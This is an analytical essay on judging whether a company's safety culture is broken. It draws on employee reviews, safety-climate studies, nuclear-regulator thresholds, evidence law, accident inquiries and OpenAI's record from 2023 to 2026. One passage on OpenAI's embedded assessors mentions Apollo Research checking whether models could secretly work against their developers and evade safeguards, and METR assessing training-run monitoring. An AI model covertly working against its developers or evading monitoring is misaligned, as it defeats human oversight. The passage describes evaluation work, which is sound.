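Staff turnover provides a second test. If a quarter of a department leaves each year, regardless of seniority, only 32% of the original members remain after four years. If a habit is still as common by then, newcomers must have acquired it somehow. A laboratory that doubles in size every year provides a faster test, because at any time at least half its staff have been there for less than a year.

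However, the newcomers may not have learned the habit from colleagues. Liu (2016), in *Corruption culture and corporate misconduct*, measured companies' attitudes to opportunistic behaviour from the cultural backgrounds of their key insiders. Companies that scored high for tolerance of it were more likely to commit accounting fraud, manipulate their earnings, backdate stock options and trade opportunistically on inside information. Liu found that this was partly because a company's attitude affected who joined or stayed. If Corran attracts people who already think dates are flexible, the habit will survive staff turnover unless the company also changes how it recruits.

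Liu's measure describes an average tendency across many companies, and a person's background is a very indirect guide to the norms of her workplace. The measure therefore doesn't justify judging a particular company by its directors' origins.

The habit can also come from the surrounding area. *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* (Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman, 2018) found that a company's rate of financial misconduct rises with that of its neighbours. The effect appeared to come from companies influencing one another, not from regional differences in enforcement. It was stronger among companies of similar size and chief executives of similar age, and local waves of financial misconduct coincided with waves of political fraud. Most leading AI laboratories have offices close to one another and hire each other's staff. A critic who finds the same lapse in several teams at one laboratory should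 therefore check whether it also occurs at nearby laboratories and in the first laboratory's offices abroad.

### Whether employee reviews predict misconduct

An outsider can't survey a company's staff but can read the anonymous reviews that many of them post on Glassdoor. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, tested whether those reviews could warn of misconduct. They compared reviews from company-years that preceded a violation with reviews from similar company-years that did not, and noted which words were more common before violations. They then used those words to predict violations they had left out when choosing the words. The data covered more than 4,000 listed companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

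According to a Wall Street Journal account that Good Jobs First reprinted, the words that signalled risk included "favoritism", "harass", "hostile", "bureaucracy" and "strict", few of which directly concern wrongdoing. The word scores improved predictions even after Campbell and Shang controlled for company size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. The scores were most useful for predicting misconduct further ahead at companies with little history of it, where a critic has the least other evidence. They also rose before employees filed whistleblower complaints.

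A measure that improves predictions across thousands of companies may still be weak evidence about any one of them. Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017) give figures that show this in *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*. They averaged about 1.1 million Glassdoor ratings by company and year, and compared the averages with the SEC's enforcement actions over false accounts. Their main sample had 14,282 company-years from 3,983 listed companies between 2008 and 2015.

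A company whose staff rated it one point lower overall, on a scale of 1 to 5, had about 42% higher odds of a fraud that the SEC acted on (e^0.349 ≈ 1.42). Such frauds occurred in only about 0.1% of company-years, so a one-point drop raises the chance from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. That rate implies only about 14 fraudulent company-years in the whole sample, so a few different cases could have changed the estimate considerably. The same drop raised the odds of a shareholder class-action lawsuit by only 4%.

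Ji and colleagues found that the rating for "culture and values" predicted fraud less strongly than overall satisfaction did. A culture rating one point lower was associated with 11% higher odds of fraud, though that rating was available only from 2012. Fraud was linked to low satisfaction in the year it occurred and the year before, but not significantly in the year after, which is some evidence that fraud didn't simply make staff unhappy. They acknowledge that dissatisfied employees may be more likely to expose fraud, in which case low ratings would predict which companies get caught.

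Publicity affects reviews too. Yuqing Zhou and Christos Makridis summarize their study of Glassdoor ratings from 2008 to 2016 in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*. They report that ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during misconduct and by 0.32 after it was announced. The earlier fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the headquarters' state and those more likely to be managers, who were presumably close enough to notice. After the announcement, ratings fell more among less educated staff and those with shorter tenure. A critic of an AI company should therefore give more weight to reviews that headquarters staff wrote before the first negative news coverage.

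Even when employee reviews predict misconduct well, they don't show whether culture caused it. Campbell and Shang wanted to capture pay, promotion and pressure from superiors as well as norms, and Ji and colleagues suggest that unattainable targets cause both unhappiness and fraud. A careful reader of Wells Fargo's reviews might have worried years before the scandal without knowing whether the sales goals or the staff's norms were to blame.

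A study of banks, *Bank safety culture, risk taking and misconduct*, comes closer to Bonta's charge that OpenAI puts growth first. It found that banks with a growth-oriented, risk-taking culture received more enforcement actions, and safety-oriented banks received fewer. The researchers also looked at differences in culture between states, which a single bank's misconduct is unlikely to have caused, and concluded that a bank's culture affects its misconduct. That argument works only if a state's culture doesn't affect misconduct in some other way, for instance by making its regulators stricter.

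### Do accidents cause a bad safety climate?

Safety climate is what employees think of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. It is easier to measure than safety culture because a questionnaire is enough. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined earlier studies to examine whether a poor climate comes before injuries or after them.

Injuries predicted the later climate of a group or organisation slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. The correlation was −0.29 when the injuries came first (10 results, combined sample of 251) and −0.24 when the climate was measured first (11 results, combined sample of 448). The margins of error overlap heavily, so the difference could be chance, and an earlier meta-analysis that mixed individual and group ratings found the reverse. But the result is enough to make surveys taken after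 an incident suspect. Answers to a survey of OpenAI's staff in August 2026 would have depended partly on the Hugging Face attack the month before.

One aspect of climate, however, employees' views of how committed managers were to safety, correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.30) than with earlier ones (−0.22). Beus and colleagues think that questions about how dangerous the job is inflate the link between climate and past injuries, since some jobs are dangerous however well managers behave.

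A correlation of −0.24 between climate and injuries is weak evidence about any one workplace. If both measures follow a bell curve, a workplace with a worse climate than average will have more injuries than average 58% of the time, compared with 42% for one with a better climate. Above-average injuries therefore favor a worse climate over a better one by a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

Nuclear power stations are a closer match for Robinson's comparison. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed 2,876 survey responses from 63 American nuclear sites, which cover 97% of the country's plants. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011.

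Sites with better culture scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns (a correlation of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011). Across all the measures, the significant correlations for the overall score ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so culture accounted for 7% to 21% of the variation. The rate of workplace accidents did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year, so a company's record on ordinary injuries may be a poor guide to how it handles its most dangerous equipment. Scores correlated more consistently with performance in the same year than with performance a year later, which fits the idea that recent trouble affects people's answers.

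The same study is also evidence that unproven complaints can be informative. The nuclear regulator counts allegations from plant staff and the public before anyone establishes whether they are true. Sites where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude" among their colleagues had more allegations in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). Many of those allegations may have been wrong, but people who trust their managers to fix a problem have less reason to take it to a regulator.

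That is consistent with Edmondson's finding that open hospital units recorded more errors, because the staff she studied reported errors inside the hospital, whereas these complaints went outside the company. A critic of an AI company would want both counts, since many internal reports and few external complaints would be reassuring, and the reverse would be a bad sign.

### Internal documents and people who quit

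Internal messages are among the best evidence of norms, because the people who write them usually aren't addressing the public. Published documents are weaker evidence. *Tone at the Top* (2020) reproduces a passage from Enron's 2000 code of ethics that lists respect, integrity, communication and excellence as the company's vision and values.

The replies to a message are often better evidence of a company's culture than the message itself. Suppose a manager at Corran writes that hospitals don't need to know about a failed test. If two of the eight recipients answer that this is unacceptable, the company has a bad manager and at least two people with better norms. If all eight reply with questions about the launch party and none objects, other people at the company probably share the manager's norm. The critic should still ask whether anyone objected by phone, and how many messages the lawyers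 read before they chose this one.

Testimony from former employees raises questions about what they saw, what they stand to gain, how they came to speak, and whether they influenced one another.

Robinson is a strong witness on what he saw, because he oversaw safety reports for 12 launches. A departing salesperson might be just as sincere but would be repeating colleagues' stories about testing. A new job at a competitor or a pending lawsuit is a reason for caution about a witness's motives. Somebody who gives up valuable shares to speak is probably sincere, though she may still be mistaken about why managers acted as they did. Robinson also called the recent safety incidents typical of the industry, which a man with a grudge against OpenAI alone would have had little reason to concede.

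How witnesses come to speak affects how much their testimony shows, because people who resign in protest are by definition those who disagreed. Suppose 500 people leave a large company over two years. If 1% of the people who leave a sound company would publicly call its culture broken, we would expect five such critics, and the chance of having none is below 1%. If 4% of those who leave a broken company would do so, we would expect 20. A few public critics are therefore no evidence against the company, even if there are enough of them to fill a news article. Twelve critics would be about five times as likely at the broken company as at the sound one, by the Poisson formula, and would raise the probability that the culture is broken from 20% to 56%.

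Those figures assume that critics decide independently whether to speak out, and former colleagues often don't. One resignation letter can prompt five more, and exit agreements can stop a whole group from speaking. A critic can look for details that appear in no earlier account and for witnesses who worked in different years. People who left for ordinary reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, may be the best witnesses, but they seldom volunteer, so somebody has to ask them.

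People who stay are also an unrepresentative group. Some stayed because they were content, and others no longer notice what shocked them when they arrived. When current staff defend a company and former staff condemn it, both may be honestly describing what they saw.

### Outside ratings of AI companies

Several organisations rate AI companies on safety. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a July 2026 review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on matters such as their safety frameworks, risk assessments and whistleblowing policies.

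Ratings like these compare several companies on the same questions, which a critic who lists one company's scandals hasn't done. They are also good at detecting broken promises, because a rater can compare this year's published protocol with last year's. But if several leading companies weaken their protocols in the same period, competition explains it at least as well as a broken culture at each of them does.

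The raters are outsiders too, so, like any outsider checking the EU code's indicators, they can mostly see policies and not what staff do with them. They could measure culture more directly by testing the reporting channels with anonymous inquiries, as Soltes did with hotlines, or by asking staff at every company the same questions confidentially.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with it as embedded assessors. An assessor with that access could look for most of the six kinds of evidence.

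Their actual task is narrower and mostly concerns models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each organisation's part:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess the alignment and the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
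- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, and will talk with the staff responsible. The company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September. Because it had already promised independent assessments in that accord, it deserves less credit for admitting the assessors than if it had volunteered.

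Access to staff is the weakest part of the arrangement for studying culture. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI keeps a list of pre-approved employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer who fears retaliation is unlikely to come forward.

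The conditions differ between assessors. Mother Jones reports that Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, but that OpenAI may withhold information from it by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, and METR's assessment will be less extensive than it had proposed. Mother Jones's parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine's criticism rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

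OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request company statements about things they learn informally. They can also publish their findings once OpenAI has removed confidential information. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, said Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" his promise.

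The limits are only weak evidence that OpenAI has something to hide. A company with excellent norms would also protect its secrets, and its lawyers would dislike unsupervised conversations if it faced a lawsuit from California. The limits mainly reduce how much the assessors can learn about norms. The assessors may well discover a failure that recurred after a warning, since Apollo will see records of flagged behaviour and of how staff intervened. They are much less likely to learn who objected, how managers responded or whom the company promoted.

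A modest number of private interviews could help show whether a company's culture is broken. Suppose that at a broken company 20% of employees have seen managers punish a colleague for raising a concern, and half of those would tell an assessor in confidence. If assessors interviewed 30 employees chosen at random, the chance that none would mention such a case is only 4%. At a sound company where just 0.5% of employees would mention one, that chance is 86%. If none of the 30 mentioned a case, a critic who had put the probability of a broken culture at 20% would lower it to about 1%.

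Now suppose OpenAI's approved list consists of senior researchers who are comfortable speaking for the company, and only 2% of them would mention a punished colleague even if the culture were broken. Thirty interviews at a broken company would then produce no complaints 55% of the time, and the same clean result would lower the critic's belief only to 14%.

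## How regulators, courts and accident inquiries reach a finding about culture

OpenAI's assessors will have a few months and limited access. Nuclear regulators, courts and accident inquiries have made similar judgements for decades, often with the power to compel answers. They differ widely in how much evidence they require, largely because their findings have different consequences.

### How the nuclear regulator counts findings

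In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had scored well on the official performance indicators. In 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its assessments of plants to take more account of safety culture.

The NRC's method starts from its inspectors' findings. An operator's failure to meet a legal requirement or its own standard is a finding if it is more than minor and the operator could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it, according to the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026). An honest mistake can therefore be a finding.

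An inspector may then tag the finding with one of three "cross-cutting" areas, so called because they affect every part of a plant. Human performance covers how staff and managers do their work. Problem identification and resolution covers whether the plant finds and fixes its faults. Safety conscious work environment covers whether people can raise concerns without fear. Inspectors tag a finding only if it reflects how the plant works now, which normally means the failure happened within the last three years and nobody has since fixed its cause.

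Enough findings with the same tag make a "theme", and a theme that lasts becomes a "cross-cutting issue". NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets these thresholds:

| Area | What makes a theme | When the NRC opens an issue |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 20 findings in 12 months | Third assessment in a row with the theme |
| Problem identification and resolution | 12 findings in 12 months | Third assessment in a row |
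| Safety conscious work environment | Within 18 months, one finding that affected more than one person, an NRC letter warning that staff may be afraid to speak, or a serious enforcement case over discrimination | Fourth assessment in a row, unless the operator has made enough progress |

The assessments take place every six months and each looks back over 12. The first and third therefore cover separate years, so a site needs at least 40 human-performance findings in two years before the NRC opens an issue. A single finding that workers are afraid to speak up can start the process. Likelihood ratios would justify this difference, since every plant has staff who skip a step in a procedure, but a sound plant should rarely have a group of workers who are afraid to report such a lapse.

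The consequences of an issue are mild. The NRC uses it to warn the operator before something worse happens, and follows up with inspections. If the next assessment repeats the issue, the regional office may ask the operator to respond in writing or at a public meeting. It may also ask the operator to assess its own safety culture, normally using people who have no responsibility for the areas under review. If the issue persists, senior officials may meet the company's board. The NRC bases decisions to shut a plant mainly on how dangerous the plant's failures are, which it grades separately.

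In effect, the NRC uses the count of tags to decide where to look for a culture problem. In 2014 guidance, NRC officials wrote that a cross-cutting issue "may be indicative of a potentially degraded safety culture", but they based conclusions about culture on further evidence. NRC assessors have a separate procedure for examining the culture itself at the worst-performing plants still allowed to operate.

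### What the count leaves out

The thresholds are the same for a site with one reactor as for a site with three, although the larger site has more equipment and more staff who can make mistakes. Whether a site reaches a threshold also depends on how hard inspectors look. NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress, describes a review expected to cut the resources for routine inspections by about 30%. If inspectors then found 30% fewer problems, a site with 25 human-performance findings a year would fall to 17 or 18 and drop below the threshold without having improved.

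Until 2026, inspectors chose from 23 narrower tags, called cross-cutting aspects. Under the October 2024 rules, described in NRC guidance, six findings with the same tag in 12 months were enough for a theme. If 20 findings were spread at random across 23 equally common tags, some tag would get six or more only about 0.4% of the time. But if one tag fitted 15% of findings at every plant, it would get six or more at about 7% of ordinary plants with 20 findings. Six findings with a rare tag were therefore much better evidence of a shared cause than six with a common one, though the rule treated them alike.

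The narrower tags were also easier to dispute. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, called the programme "too subjective" in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), but wanted to keep it because nothing else in the oversight process captured safety culture. He asked staff to look for objective measures. Ho Nieh, another commissioner, opposed that search in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025). He argued that the NRC has few experts on organisations and that its resident inspectors would notice a decline anyway. He also said internal reviews from 2014 and 2020 had shown that the programme wasn't producing the intended results and that staff spent a lot of effort on issues of low significance.

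The commission dropped the 23 aspects and kept the three areas. It also told staff to reconsider the thresholds or find another objective test, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memo by the commission's secretary (Safford, 2026). The numbers in the table were still in force at the end of August 2026. An operator can no longer dispute which of the 23 aspects fits a mistake, but 20 findings about human performance may now have little in common.

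Nieh's complaint about low significance is less persuasive. About 99% of findings are of very low safety significance, but an early warning has to rely on small failures because it must come before the large ones. Its usefulness depends on whether small failures predict large ones, which Bates and Neyman had to assume about accidents.

### Why courts distrust a defendant's record

American courts are much warier of relying on a bad record. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using a person's other wrongs to argue that the person has a bad character and therefore did wrong on a particular occasion. Courts have generally applied the ban to companies too. If a hospital sued Corran over a backdated contract, its lawyer couldn't argue that Corran bribed a buyer last year and is therefore the sort of company that backdates contracts.

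In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character because juries may give it too much weight, even though it is relevant. Jurors may treat a likelihood ratio of 2 as if it were 20, or decide that a bad defendant deserves to lose regardless of the evidence. A critic who multiplies the prior odds by the correct likelihood ratio can avoid the first mistake but may still make the second.

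Rule 404 allows other wrongs as evidence of something besides character, such as a plan, knowledge or the absence of an accident. English courts had long accepted a similar argument. When George Joseph Smith was tried in 1915 for drowning his wife in the bath, the court let prosecutors prove that two later wives had drowned in the same way. The jury didn't need a view of his character to see that three such accidents were very unlikely. The five lost messages at Corran, each of which would have shown when a manager learned of a fault, support a similar argument.

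Under Rule 406, a lawyer may use a person's habit, or an organisation's routine practice, to show that they followed it on a particular occasion. A habit is a regular response to a specific situation, so judges ask how many examples there are and how often the person did something else. In *Reyes v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1979), a railway tried to prove that a man hit by its train had been drunk at the time by citing his four convictions for public drunkenness in three and a half years. The appeal court refused to call that a habit. Four nights are a small share of nearly 1,300, even allowing for nights when he was drunk but not arrested.

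The same test is useful outside court. Six backdated contracts would show a routine practice at Corran if its managers signed only seven contracts just after a quarter ended, but not if they signed 4,000. The claim "Nobody delays a launch for an unfinished test" also describes a response to a specific situation, so a critic can support it by counting the launches that had unfinished tests and how many of those went ahead on time.

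### Patterns and customs

Some American lawsuits are about the pattern itself. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of refusing to hire black and Hispanic people as long-distance drivers. In 1971, they made up 9% of the company's 6,472 employees but only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, where 9% would have been about 160.

The Supreme Court required proof that discrimination was the company's regular practice, not just isolated or sporadic acts. The government met that standard by combining the figures with testimony about more than 40 specific instances. The figures showed that the shortage was too large to be due to chance, and the testimony made innocent explanations, such as a lack of applicants, less plausible.

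The finding also meant that courts would presume the company had discriminated against any rejected applicant from either group unless the company proved otherwise. This resembles raising the prior for each new accusation once a broken culture is established, but courts allow it only after someone has proved the practice separately.

A claim against a city needs a similar link between the act and the organisation. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a person whose rights were violated has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. It isn't enough that the city employed the person who did it. A custom doesn't have to be written down, but it must be so widespread and settled that it works like a written rule.

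The central question is often how similar the incidents must be. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison in Louisiana, 14 of them on death row, after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a laboratory report that would have helped him. He argued that the district attorney had failed to train his staff despite clear warnings, and a jury awarded him $14 million. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Louisiana courts had reversed four convictions in the previous ten years because the same office had withheld evidence. The majority thought those cases were too different to have warned the district attorney, because none involved blood tests or other scientific evidence.

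Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, stressing that several prosecutors had taken part in the concealment and arguing that disregard for the duty to disclose was pervasive in the office. The four earlier cases are irrelevant if the suspected norm is "we hide blood tests", but they are good examples if it is "we hide whatever would help the defence". Critics can always make incidents look alike by describing the norm more broadly, so they should choose the narrowest norm that explains all the incidents and then ask what else it predicts. It is also hard to estimate from four reversals how often prosecutors withheld evidence, because most defendants never find out.

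### Culture as a ground for conviction in Australia

Australian federal prosecutors can use a company's culture to convict it. Many crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and section 12.3 of the Criminal Code attributes these to a company that authorised or permitted the crime. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the board or a senior manager was involved, that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

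The section defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either in the company generally or in the part of it where the crime took place. Including parts of a company is a sensible way to deal with the objection that a company has no single mind. But the definition also includes policies and rules, so it would cover the version of Corran in which a bonus explained all the backdating.

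The Australian Law Reform Commission found in its 2020 report on corporate criminal responsibility that prosecutors had hardly used these provisions, although they had applied to federal crimes generally for more than 18 years. One reason is that parliament excluded them from important statutes, including the part of the Corporations Act that covers financial services. Another is probably the difficulty of proof. Unless a prosecutor has evidence such as an e-mail in which a senior manager approved the crime, she has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a norm existed.

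The provisions may have encouraged companies to take compliance more seriously without ever reaching court, but low use can't show whether they did.

### What three inquiries added to the accidents

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked beyond the physical cause, a piece of insulating foam that had struck the wing during launch, and asked why NASA had kept flying with foam that came loose. Its investigators held more than 200 formal interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents.

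The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures, although the design requirements allowed for none. During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried three times to get images of the damaged wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers didn't pursue the requests. The board compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes, where the people who judged technical safety didn't also have to keep to the schedule. It noted that the reasoning about foam closely resembled the reasoning about Challenger's seals 17 years earlier.

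The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It also blamed shrinking budgets and pressure to finish part of the space station by February 2004. These pressures may explain why managers were reluctant to hear bad news in 2003, but they explain much less well why NASA had been accepting foam damage since the early 1980s.

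After a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, BP appointed a panel under former secretary of state James Baker to examine safety oversight and culture at its five American refineries. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion. The panel and its staff interviewed about 700 people and received roughly 7,500 responses to a confidential survey. Technical experts also examined how each refinery managed its most dangerous equipment.

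Baker's panel reported in 2007 that low injury rates had misled BP. The company had worked hard to reduce injuries to individual workers, and took the improving figures as a sign that its refineries were safe. But most injuries come from things like falls and burns, while the risk of an explosion depends on how well the company maintains its valves, vessels and alarms. A refinery can therefore reduce its injuries without reducing that risk.

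The survey also allowed a comparison between BP's refineries. The panel described a very open and trusting environment at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state, but found no such environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. This difference suggests that BP's central policies were not the whole explanation. The panel also doubted that these weaknesses were limited to BP, so its report is evidence about BP's norms but doesn't show that BP was worse than other oil companies.

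Congress ordered the third inquiry after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration appointed 24 experts. They took part in more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, drew on seven surveys and met staff at six sites. In February 2024 they reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some employees, including Boeing engineers who check designs on the regulator's behalf, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

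The Boeing experts also found a structural reason for such doubts. Boeing had reorganised the management of those engineers to make interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed in a downturn. A new rule could prevent this, so this part of the report describes incentives more than norms. In January 2024, as the experts were finishing their work, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. They had no mandate to investigate it, but wrote that such quality problems had increased their concern.

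The investigators used the accidents as a reason to look, then relied mainly on evidence that a count of accidents couldn't supply, and none of these findings depended on a long list of accidents.

### Do inquiries always find a bad culture?

Inquiries start from a disaster and work backwards, which can expose them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About a quarter of those who judged the risk in advance thought the precautions were necessary. Of those who judged the same evidence after learning that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking them.

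Suppose that, partly because of this bias, inquiries would blame culture after 95% of disasters at organisations with a broken culture and 80% of those at organisations with a sound one. The likelihood ratio is 1.19, so a finding that blamed culture would raise a 50% belief that the culture was broken to only 54%.

Investigators don't always blame culture. When a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power and landed short of the runway at Heathrow in January 2008, Britain's air accident investigators traced the loss of power to ice in the fuel system and didn't blame the airline's norms. But this only partly answers the objection that investigators always find a culture problem, because the BP and Boeing panels had instructions to examine safety culture, and a panel with that task will usually find something wrong with it.

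The better reply is to examine the evidence separately from the verdict. Cameras recorded foam loss before anyone knew that it would destroy a shuttle, and the board's 80% figure is based on every mission with usable pictures, so hindsight can't have selected the cases. The BP survey took place after the Texas City explosion, which probably made staff there more critical. The explosion is less likely to explain the poor results at Toledo and Whiting, though workers there had read the same news.

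Evidence that requires interpretation is more vulnerable to hindsight. The engineers' three requests for pictures look like a clear warning now, but managers may have declined similar requests on flights that landed safely. The NRC's counts avoid this problem because inspectors tag a failure before they know whether it will lead to anything.

### How sure one needs to be before acting

A person who has to act on a finding about culture can make two mistakes, and their costs determine how sure she needs to be. Call the probability that the culture is broken p. Let C1 be the cost of acting if the culture is sound, and C2 the cost of doing nothing if it is broken. The expected cost of acting wrongly is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when:

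p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives p × (C1 + C2) > C1, so she should act when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The costs below are invented, except those in the last row, which follow the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

| Decision about Corran | C1 | C2 | Act if the probability exceeds |
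|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator interviews 30 employees in confidence | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| A civil court rules against the company | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Hospitals bar it from new contracts | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| A criminal court convicts it | 10 | 1 | 91% |

After managers ignored a written safety commitment, the probability that Corran's culture was broken was 33%. That is more than enough to justify the interviews, but not enough for anything else in the table. If Corran's culture is sound, the interviews would take a few days of its employees' time, whereas a wrongful conviction could ruin the company.

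An inspection also differs from the other decisions because it produces evidence. Suppose the interviews would reveal several separate cases of punished objectors at 80% of broken companies and 10% of sound ones. If they do, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability rises from 33% to 80%, which is enough for the hospitals to act but not for a conviction. If they don't, it falls to 10%. That is still above 5%, but a second round of the same interviews would probably reveal little and so prevent less harm than the first. C2 should include only the harm that the action would avert.

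A low threshold also makes some disagreements less important. Oriel's five incidents gave probabilities of 2%, 28%, 83% and 85% that it was twice as prone to misconduct as other companies, depending on the reference class. Three of the four would justify an inspection at a 5% threshold, so people who disagree about the reference class could still agree to inspect. Only two would justify a step that required 50%, and none would justify a conviction.

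The rule is not enough when a regulator has inspectors for only three companies and 30 are above the threshold. The regulator then has to rank them, for example by how much harm each inspection would probably prevent. People also disagree about the costs. The company bears most of C1 and the public most of C2, so each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

A probability above the threshold may still not be enough for a verdict. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator chosen at random is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, yet hardly anyone thinks a civil court should order him to pay on that evidence alone. The evidence isn't about anything he did, and it would count equally against the 499 who bought tickets.

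The prior probability of a broken culture is evidence of the same type, since it comes from other companies. An inspector can use it freely when deciding which companies to inspect. But if a court punished Corran mainly because many similar companies have bad cultures, Corran would have less reason to improve its own norms, since it would be punished whether they were good or bad.

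## OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026, with Anthropic as a comparison

No inquiry with powers like those of the Columbia board has examined OpenAI's conduct as a whole. Outsiders instead have a list of incidents, most of which critics chose. OpenAI has answered most of the charges, and its answers help show where it and its critics actually disagree.

### The board, the exit agreements and the promised computing power

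On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Goldman recounts that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, led the push. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to that summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not a dispute about product safety or finances, and judged that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

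Boards rarely accuse a chief executive of this in public, so the accusation would be surprising at a well-run company. But it concerned one man's dealings with a few directors, so it is weak evidence about norms that thousands of people share. The employees' support for Altman is also hard to interpret. They may have trusted him, but many owned a stake that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

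In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested (already earned) equity. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Vox then reported that Altman had signed company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers.

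His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. But the lawyers and personnel staff who drafted and sent out the exit agreements must have known the terms, so the agreements are better evidence of a norm than the board's accusation is. That norm is about secrecy, though, and we can infer little from it about how engineers test models.

The dispute over computing power began in July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of what it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had not received what OpenAI had promised. Whether that broke the pledge depends on how one reads it, since 20% spread over four years could have meant very little in the first ten months. OpenAI disbanded the team when its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and said it would spread the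 work across its other research groups.

As he left OpenAI, Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private lawsuit over harm to a ChatGPT user. The plaintiff alleges that Altman did not keep his word, saying he overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week to release GPT-4o sooner.

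Several governments have made related claims. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026) describes one suit, and by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The company replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it. The number of lawsuits partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT. Those about GPT-4o may also stem from a single decision to launch early, in which case a critic should count them as one incident.

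The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can dissolve a team and continue its work elsewhere. A critic would need to know how many people did the work before and after.

### An intrusion that came out late

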